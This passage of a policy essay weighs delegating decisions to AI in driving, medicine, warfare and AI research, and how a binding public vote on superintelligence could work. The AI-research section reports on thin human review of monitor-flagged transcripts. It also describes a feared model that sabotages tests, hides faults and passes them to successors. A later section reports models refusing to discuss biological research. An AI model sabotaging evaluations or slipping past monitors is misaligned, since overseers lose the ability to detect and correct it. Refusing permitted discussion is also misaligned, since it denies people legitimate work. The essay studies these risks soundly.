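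The evidence on safety is good. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo did the analysis itself, but only a very large bias could produce a gap of that size. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three deaths if humans drove 270 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

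An average can also hide a particular weakness. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban followed incidents in which three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that the construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But a fault in shared software, unlike one driver's bad habit, can affect the whole fleet. If a fault causes a crash, passengers and other road users suffer the injuries, though they can usually seek compensation from the company.

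Taking the permission back was fairly easy. The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and its driverless-testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

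The DMV could act quickly because anyone can see a car drive into a construction zone, and a motorist's video made one of the incidents widely known. Passengers could also still find human drivers. A ban would cause much more trouble in a city where the taxi drivers had left the trade and most young people had never learned to drive.

### Diagnosis and prescriptions

Medical regulators approve machines one task at a time. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. In the trial behind that decision, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues found that it detected 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those who didn't. The company accepted legal liability for the system's errors, but a patient whose disease it missed could still lose some sight.

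Stronger evidence comes from a Swedish trial in which Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening supported by AI. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial is better evidence for using AI alongside a doctor than for replacing one.

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The legislature had passed a law allowing such experiments, and a state office approved this one without a vote by patients. The company's evidence was that its system had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement with doctors can't show that a machine is better than they are, and urgent care is a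 different job from renewing prescriptions.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. That may be acceptable for a cholesterol drug, especially if patients would otherwise run out of it, but less so for a drug that is dangerous at the wrong dose. The company took out malpractice insurance for the system, which helps with compensation.

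Utah can end its trial at any time, but it is less certain that doctors will still be able to do the work they delegated. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using AI. The study was observational, and changes in the patients or workload may have contributed to the drop. But if the doctors had lost some of their skill, a hospital that switched the software off would have provided worse care than it did before buying it.

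### Military targeting

Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, set up the Pentagon's Project Maven with a memo in April 2017. The project's software at first picked out objects in drone footage. The later Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines many sources of intelligence to help soldiers find and choose targets. Congress has paid for Maven without holding a separate vote on how much of a commander's judgement it may replace, and no independent regulator tests weapons software for the Pentagon. Probably the most effective outside objection came from Google's staff, thousands of whom signed a letter against the company's work on the project. Google let its contract lapse, and the project continued with other companies.

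The early case for Maven had little to do with accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. It has probably improved since, but outsiders can't check. What it offered was speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 in Iraq. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Shared equally among 20 people, that would leave each of them

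20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 seconds

per decision. Someone working at that rate can approve or reject a target, but has little time to look for evidence that the machine missed.

A human approved a fatal error by an older system in much this way. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. When the targets are on the ground, the people harmed by errors are often foreign civilians, who have no vote in the country that built the system and little prospect of compensation.

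The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every strike, and the department can rewrite it without Congress. The United States and China have put even less in writing together. In their accounts of a November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, both governments affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader promise to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

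The Pentagon could switch Maven off, but 20 people could then no longer do the work of 2,000, and an enemy might keep its own system running. Mills reports that Dario Amodei has argued that democracies might one day need weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, if their enemies use such weapons first. That may be true, but the least careful country would then decide how much judgement every other country's soldiers keep.

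### AI research itself

AI companies are also handing over their own research to machines. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, divides this process into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Executives and managers authorise each step, and the public has no part in it.

The transfer has gone furthest in execution. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026. It also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and used Claude models to rate how much of the work AI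 did. This is a practical way to rate so many tasks, but it means that Anthropic also relies on Claude to measure its reliance on Claude.

Review is going the same way. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. At most one transcript in a million therefore reaches a human. Anthropic sensibly picks the ones that look most serious, but its staff will rarely see anything the monitors miss. Reading 50 random transcripts as well wouldn't help much. If one in every thousand contained a serious problem, the chance of finding at least one would be

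1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

a week.

People still make the main decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, says that humans set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Pistillo and colleagues found that senior staff still approve expensive training runs and releases. But in one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the overall direction. Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI systems would eventually lead research groups and give humans orders.

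The pressure to delegate the remaining decisions comes partly from arithmetic. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to find bottlenecks, also applies to a company that gives work to AI. If AI does 90% of a project's work ten times as fast as people do, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this to 9.2. The company gets exactly the same gain if it keeps the old AI and hands over nine tenths of the work that people still do. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing the waits could make them up to five times as fast, a gain that a manager under pressure from competitors will find hard to refuse.

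It is only partly clear whether machines do AI research better than people. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. This shows that the systems are capable, but not that they can be trusted. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will unknowingly put such a model in charge of research, and that the model will pass its faults on to its successors while sabotaging the tests that might reveal them. The company would have agreed to delegate the research but not to what the model did with it, so it would be hard to say whether authority had been given or taken.

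That error could harm everyone, yet outsiders know only what the companies choose to tell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote that governance of the AI systems companies use internally "appears absent". Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that evidence on automated research depended on patchy, voluntary disclosures. There has been some progress since. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out figures that other labs could publish. OpenAI has agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months and publicly explain the limits on their access (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Apollo offers monitoring tools, so it stands to gain from closer scrutiny, but its most worrying figures come from the labs.

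The labs can still take back the work they have given to AI models, because people make the final decisions and older, better understood models exist. Taking it back will get harder. One lab has acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". If several generations of models had helped train one another, staff who found a serious fault might not know how many generations they had to go back.

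### The right to a human decision

Some laws let people insist on human involvement in decisions about them. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is the usual example. The right does not apply where a law authorises the decision, a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. In the last two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

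Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to avoid it by employing someone to click "approve". Courts have made that harder. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber in a case about deactivated drivers' accounts, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Since 2025, a qualified clinician, not an algorithm, has had to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

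Having a human in the process may not improve the decision. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight required. Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine. His argument is quite persuasive for a cancer scan, but less so when someone wants to explain circumstances the machine's designers never considered, or wants an official to answer for the result.

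Article 22 also does little in most of the four fields. It can help a patient in some cases, but it wasn't written for the way a car brakes, and military targeting is outside the regulation. A lab that lets AI design an experiment isn't making a decision about any particular person. Individual rights do little to slow a gradual transfer either. If 99% of loan applicants accept the computer's answer, a bank has little reason to keep many staff who can decide loans themselves, and the other 1% may have their applications reviewed by someone with no practice. Legislatures can also weaken the right, as Britain did with its own version in 2025.

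### What a public vote would add

A competent regulator is usually better than an electorate at deciding whether a machine is safe enough for a particular job. The DMV could study Waymo's incidents and change a permit without millions of voters having to learn how the cars handle construction zones. If San Franciscans had voted in 2023, they might have kept out cars that seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Regulators also make mistakes, but they can correct them sooner than voters could by referendum.

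A public decision, whether by referendum or through elected representatives, is more useful where the evidence can't settle what people should want.

| Field | What a regulator could settle | What the public would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Whether they are safe enough for freeways | Whether people may still drive themselves |
| Medicine | Whether a system diagnoses accurately | Whether patients can insist on a doctor, and who pays for it |
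| Military targeting | How often a system misidentifies a target | Whether a machine may ever choose whom to kill |
| AI research | How much of the work people really check | Whether AI may build its successors without human approval |

The public could also consider how much has been delegated to AI in total. The DMV can't refuse a freeway permit because hospitals have delegated too much to AI, and the Food and Drug Administration has no say over the Pentagon. Each agency could do its job well while people lost the ability to run most of what they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. Such measures couldn't show how much delegation is too much, since that depends on how much people value running things themselves, but they would give legislators something to debate before the total became hard to reverse.

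Of the four fields, AI research is the one where the case for a public vote now is strongest. In driving and medicine, a regulator can already refuse, and soldiers at least answer to an elected government. Nobody outside the labs is clearly responsible for deciding whether machines may run AI research, though a failure could harm people everywhere. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the labs expect to finish handing AI research over to machines between 2027 and 2028.

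## What a binding public decision would need

If the labs' forecast is right, the public has until 2027 or 2028 to decide whether machines may run AI research. A vote alone wouldn't settle it. Something has to trigger the decision, and somebody has to write the question, choose who answers it, get honest evidence from the labs, count the votes, enforce the result and set a date for asking again. If one of these steps is weak, the others can be wasted. France's climate convention had willing members and clear votes, but no way to make the president keep his promise.

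### When to ask, and what to ask

If a government can choose when to ask the public, it can put off asking indefinitely, so a law should specify in advance what triggers the decision. The trigger could be a calendar date, a petition, a serious incident or a measured level of AI capability. A date is hard to evade but may come too late. If the trigger is an incident, everyone will be paying attention, but they will be deciding in a panic.

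If a public vote depends on a capability threshold, someone has to judge when a model has crossed it, and at present the labs judge their own models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a recent example. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, one of its thresholds for biological risk, but added protective measures as a precaution. The post doesn't accuse the company of bad faith. But a vote that depended on CB-2 would not have been triggered, even though the company was worried enough to add protections. To cover such cases, the post proposes warning levels below the main threshold.

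A threshold also has to leave enough time for the decision. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in November. If an assembly as long as the French one had begun in February, it would have reported in the autumn, when Claude was probably leading close to a quarter of the research. The safest trigger is probably a date or an early warning level, whichever comes first, and an outside body should take the measurement.

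The question put to the public has to allow "no" as an answer. In August 2026, Landemore proposed asking hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. People could reject superintelligence in answering the second question, but whoever summarised the replies would decide whether that counted as a vote against building it.

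Whoever drafts the options can also decide the result. Suppose 60% of voters oppose building superintelligence now and 40% support it. If the ballot offers a permanent ban, a ten-year ban and permission, the two bans may get 30% each, and permission wins with 40%. Holding two votes would avoid this. Voters would first decide whether anyone may build superintelligence before a stated date, and they would vote on the conditions only if "yes" won. The first ballot would still need a fairly exact definition of superintelligence. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union without choosing what would replace membership, and Parliament argued for more than three years about what they had meant.

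### Who answers, and on what evidence

The whole electorate, its elected representatives or a body drawn by lot could answer the question. A lottery gives every person a roughly equal chance of selection, as *Reimagining Democracy for AI* explains, but people can decline. According to Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, typically only 8 to 13% of those whom organisers invite to a citizens' assembly accept. Suppose the public is evenly split on superintelligence, but 12% of opponents accept the invitation and only 8% of supporters do. Opponents then make up

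12 / (12 + 8) = 60%

of the assembly, and a larger assembly would have the same bias. Organisers can reduce it by paying members, arranging childcare and balancing the draw by people's initial opinions. A country could also make service compulsory, as many do for juries, though people who resent being there may not deliberate very well.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes sensible limits on an assembly's role. It argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to working out why a model escaped, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act at once, within limits an assembly had set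 beforehand. This resembles Dahl's distinction between estimating a risk and deciding whether to take it, though the assembly's members would still depend on others for the estimate.

At present, the people who assess what AI models can do usually work inside a lab or need the lab's permission to look. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, tries to protect its independence by publishing its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. It also reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. These are good practices, but if an evaluator declines, the public gets no report. A binding decision would need a law that let inspectors enter labs without an invitation and question staff under oath, and that protected employees who contradicted their employer. A levy on all the labs could pay the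 inspectors, so that no single lab could stop their funding.

Honest experts can also end up making the decision themselves, as happened in Michigan. In 2018 its voters amended the state constitution to give a commission of ordinary citizens, chosen through three rounds of random selection, final authority over the drawing of electoral districts. Bagenstos (2026), in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, judges the commission's first cycle an overall success, with maps that scored exceptionally well on fairness between the parties. He helped draft the amendment, so he has some interest in its success, but he is frank about what went wrong.

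The commissioners deferred almost entirely to their voting-rights experts, who wrongly told them to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35 and 45% in the districts concerned. This advice went against the commissioners' own judgement and the strong objections of Detroit residents. A federal court then struck down several Detroit-area districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders. The amendment had strict rules to keep political insiders off the commission but no comparable rules to restrain experts, and the commission had hired only one outside voting-rights lawyer.

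An assembly on superintelligence would depend on experts even more heavily, so it should hire at least two teams with different employers and outlooks. If each team is wrong one time in five and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in twenty-five. When only one is wrong, the members will at least see from the teams' disagreement that there may be an error.

### The rule, the penalty and the next vote

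A supermajority makes sense if opponents could lose far more than supporters, and DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends looking for common ground that a supermajority can accept. But even a large majority may not be enough if it comes from one side of a divided society. Michigan's redistricting commission can adopt a map only if the majority includes at least two Democrats, two Republicans and two members who belong to neither party. The EU's Council usually needs the support of 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A worldwide vote to permit superintelligence could similarly require two thirds of all votes and a majority in most regions, so that a few very large countries couldn't pass it alone. But each extra condition gives another group the power to block the decision.

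Fines are the simplest way to enforce the result. But a fine deters a lab only if

fine > gain from cheating / chance of getting caught

If a lab expects to gain $100 billion and has an even chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $200 billion to deter it. The EU's AI Act caps fines on the makers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expects to automate much of the economy could treat that as an ordinary business cost. A regulator would probably also need physical powers, such as ordering the shutdown of a data centre or cutting off its supply of chips. Even these powers could fail if a lab improved its existing models without a large new training run, or moved the work to a country that hadn't joined the agreement.

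The decision should also have an expiry date. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a worldwide climate assembly in the early 1970s. Its members might have concluded that air pollution was important and climate change a long-term problem, and people could have cited that conclusion for decades as a reason not to act. An assembly in 2027 could be just as wrong about AI, in either direction.

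Asking again has its own danger. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008. Their government won some concessions, asked again 16 months later and got a yes. That was fairly harmless, because a country can leave a treaty. But suppose each vote on superintelligence has a 20% chance of wrongly producing a yes. If the government asks five times, the chance of at least one wrong yes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

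Requiring two yes votes in a row would cut this to about 13%, assuming the errors are independent. One no vote should be enough to keep the prohibition until the next review.

### A global citizens' assembly, step by step

A month before Landemore and Tang called for a worldwide citizens' assembly, Landemore had proposed a process for reaching one, with three tiers that run at different speeds. First, AI models would consult an enormous number of people online and draft a statement of what those people want from the technology. This might take only months, so the world would have at least a first draft if superintelligence arrived early. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the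 earlier text.

The global assembly could follow the methods that national ones already use, starting with a lottery. Nobody has a list of everyone in the world, so the organisers would first draw places at random, then draw people from those places. The organisers of a global climate assembly in 2021 did this by picking 100 points on a map, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen, and asking local organisations to recruit candidates near each point.

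The number of people they draw matters. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who hold an opinion. The margin is widest when p is one half. It is then 9.8 percentage points for 100 people and 3.1 points for 1,000. If a 100-member assembly votes 55 to 45, a different draw could easily have gone the other way.

The organisers would then balance the draw. If each person counts equally, the regions get very unequal numbers of seats. The table uses the UN's population estimates for 2025 and gives any leftover seats to the regions with the largest remaining fractions of a seat.

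| Region | Share of world population | Seats out of 100 | Seats out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.7% | 59 | 587 |
| Africa | 18.8% | 19 | 188 |
| Europe | 9.0% | 9 | 91 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.1% | 8 | 81 |
| Northern America | 4.7% | 5 | 47 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 0 | 6 |

Because seats would be allocated by population, the United States would have about 42 of the 1,000, although it has many of the leading labs. India and China would have about 350 between them. This may be the hardest part for the US government to accept. In a 100-member assembly, Oceania would have no seat unless the organisers made an exception. Some governments might forbid the lottery or punish members for what they said. If China refused to take part, the assembly would not represent about a sixth of the world's people, and it would lack the main country that Americans want reassurance about.

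The members would then spend several weeks or months on the evidence. They would read briefings that both supporters and opponents had checked, question the two expert teams and call their own witnesses. They would talk mostly in small groups, because 1,000 people can't all take part in one conversation. Groups of ten would mean 100 groups, each needing a moderator and interpreters.

Small groups have a statistical cost, because people who talk together come to think alike. If the correlation between members of the same group is 0.1, the assembly's 1,000 votes carry as much information as

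1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 526

independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to about 4.3 points. Organisers can limit this by mixing the groups each day.

At the end, each member would vote alone and in secret. The assembly's size matters even more if approval requires two thirds of the votes. Suppose 60% of the world would vote yes after deliberating. An assembly of 100 would still reach 67 yes votes by chance about 9% of the time, and permit something the world would not have permitted. An assembly of 1,000 would reach 667 only about once in 100,000 times.

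The organisers would then publish the question, the votes by region, the minority's reasons, and all the evidence except what could help someone build a weapon. They should also explain how they chose the experts. People who weren't in the room are more likely to accept an unwelcome result if they can follow how the members reached it.

Some of what a binding public decision would need already exists. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of citizens' assemblies, counts ten European Citizens' Panels that have brought together about 2,000 randomly selected people from across the EU. It also proposes parallel juries on safety, jobs and rights, with another jury to settle conflicts between them. But EU members share laws and a parliament, which the world as a whole lacks. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist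 AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a lasting global assembly, with climate as its first subject.

### Laws, referendums and treaties

The quickest way to bind a lab would be a national licensing law that made training above a certain level illegal until a regulator had approved it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body in 2023, but Congress didn't create one. Licensing would still leave the legislature to decide whether to allow superintelligence, unless the law barred the regulator from licensing it before a public vote.

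The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, but California lets citizens put laws to a statewide vote, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. Californian voters could therefore regulate two of the most important labs without waiting for Congress. But Californians are about 0.5% of the world's people, Congress might override them, and the labs could train their models in another state.

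Treaties can apply across borders, but they bind only the governments that join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty still gave inspectors regular access to nuclear sites in most countries, and no agreement on AI provides for comparable inspections.

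| Route | What would make it binding | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | A regulator and courts that can stop an unlicensed lab | It covers one country, and the labs lobby the people who write it |
| Referendum | A constitution or law that gives the result legal force | A vague question, a badly informed campaign or a government that ignores the result |
| Treaty | Ratification, inspections and penalties | Important countries stay out, cheat or leave |
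| Global citizens' assembly | A prior promise by governments to act on the result | Governments break the promise or never make it |

These routes would work better together. An assembly could set the limit, legislatures could turn it into licensing law, and a treaty could let each country check that the others had done the same. Starting with the countries that have leading labs would matter more than getting every country to sign.

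### What existing international bodies can do

The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, and neither can give orders to an AI lab. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all governments can take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments shared evidence. The panel warned in its preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

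The Dialogue meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement on anything substantial harder. Most governments can also attend without consulting their own people. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to place community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of this process. In July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue.

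At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

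Common methods of verification would be very useful, because every route in the table needs evidence from inside the labs. But Guterres didn't propose a public vote, and he leaves office at the end of December. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's work on AI. The successor will have the same legal limits. The General Assembly can recommend that a country regulate its labs but can't compel it to. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

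Smaller groups can move faster. On 9 November, France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Together they have less than 2% of the world's people. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

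The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. That is true, but each of them can use it as an excuse not to act. The Netherlands has more power than its size suggests, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on. If the signatories ever wanted to enforce a limit, they could start with those machines.

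### Power, capture and accountability

Landemore concedes that no court could enforce her global constitution for AI. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite and which sometimes damages their reputations when they ignore it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of computing power and chips. But the Declaration gained its influence over decades, and the labs' own timetable leaves a year or two. Exclusion is also less of a threat to the United States, which has many of the leading labs and the main designer of their chips.

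A country can choose to give a citizens' assembly binding power. Michigan's voters gave final authority to people chosen by lot, and a legislature could do something similar for a single decision. Between 1988 and 2005, Congress used independent commissions to decide which military bases to close. Once the president had approved a commission's list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. This let members accept closures that they would probably have fought one at a time. Congress could give an assembly's verdict on superintelligence the same status, so that it would become law if Congress did nothing. A later Congress could repeal the arrangement, but only openly.

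Capture is harder to prevent. Revel and Pénigaud think the major weakness of citizens' assemblies is their dependence on sponsors and organising committees, who choose the experts, set the priorities and control the pace. They add that assemblies have mostly failed to redefine the questions they are given. A government that wanted a yes could appoint friendly organisers to steer the assembly towards one.

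Dividing the work would help. One body could run the lottery, supporters and opponents could each choose half of the witnesses, and the members could vote to change the question. Michigan's experience suggests that strict rules keep out the people they name, but it also shows the danger of naming only one kind of insider. An AI assembly would have to guard against lab employees, ministers, campaigners and its own consultants.

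Nobody can vote out an assembly's members, which is a serious objection to giving them the last word. Supporters can reply that members have no careers to protect and must live under the decision themselves, but people who lose because of the decision still cannot vote anyone out. In Michigan, a court made the correction, but no comparable court could review a global assembly. It would be safer for the assembly to propose a decision and for voters or an elected legislature to confirm it, especially if the proposal is to go ahead. A refusal has less need of confirmation, because the next vote can reverse it.

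### AI inside the process

AI could help to translate and summarise the discussions of an assembly of 1,000 people from dozens of countries. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. British participants in groups of about five wrote their opinions on divisive public questions. The system drafted statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the likely favourite. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

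More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The advantage over human mediators is modest, but a machine can serve hundreds of groups at once. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that this design would scale easily, because it needs a personalised model of each participant's preferences.

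*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of deciding how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. The 746 American participants tried all three: joining the discussion themselves, having an AI agent interview them and then argue on their behalf, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI.

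Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire, and on the simpler ten-point scale the agents recovered a little over half of the gap. The "direct" discussion had just one human, with AI agents playing everybody else, so the study can't show how agents compare with a real assembly. When the researchers asked participants to imagine talking with other people instead, opinion was evenly split.

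The same researchers ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. Agents pulled the final budget further towards their own side if they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less. Speaking later also helped, as did running on Claude instead of one of the four other models. In a real vote, people who learned these tricks could gain an advantage. Of the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation. The researchers also lost 53 discussions because models refused to talk about biological research, and an assembly on the dangers of AI couldn't use a mediator that refuses to discuss those dangers.

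Large online consultations have a less visible problem. Suppose 10,000 people each submit one idea, and each of them rates 50 of the others. The ratings then cover only

50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

of the possible combinations of person and idea, so software has to decide which ideas people see and estimate the missing answers. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, finds that researchers have hardly studied which algorithms would do this fairly. Even a definition of a fair selection is still partly an open question. An organiser who chose the software could therefore influence the outcome without changing a single comment.

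The models may have leanings. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and in some cases more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. She suggests using several models and recording their disagreements. That would help, but the models would still come from a few labs, and a summary written by one lab's model would influence the decision on whether that lab may continue.

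A mistake in translating the ballot question could affect everyone who reads it in that language, so human translators should agree on the final wording in every language, even if machines translate the discussions.

A binding decision would need real participants, because AI models imitating a representative sample can't accept a risk of death on other people's behalf. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise such simulations because they substitute for genuine participation. An experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives a practical reason to distrust them as well. Agents for simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, and the discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Simulations could still be useful for finding confusing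 questions before real people see them.

Revel and Pénigaud would let AI summaries guide public debate but not bind anyone, partly because nobody can hold a model morally responsible for its choices as they can an official or a judge. This seems the right limit for a decision about superintelligence, where the AI summarising the debate might be an earlier version of the system people are deciding about. People should cast the votes and be able to count them without the software.

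### Ballot campaigns run by machines

A referendum involves more people than an assembly, but it also exposes more people to propaganda. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) warns that AI could draft ballot initiatives, help collect signatures and tailor arguments to each voter. He imagines a European country in 2029 where posts from invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers fill online forums, and a mass deportation law passes with 58% of the vote. His real examples are inconclusive. A fake recording of a liberal candidate circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election, but Altman claims only that it may have affected the result. He also mentions the Brexit vote, which took place years before today's generative AI.

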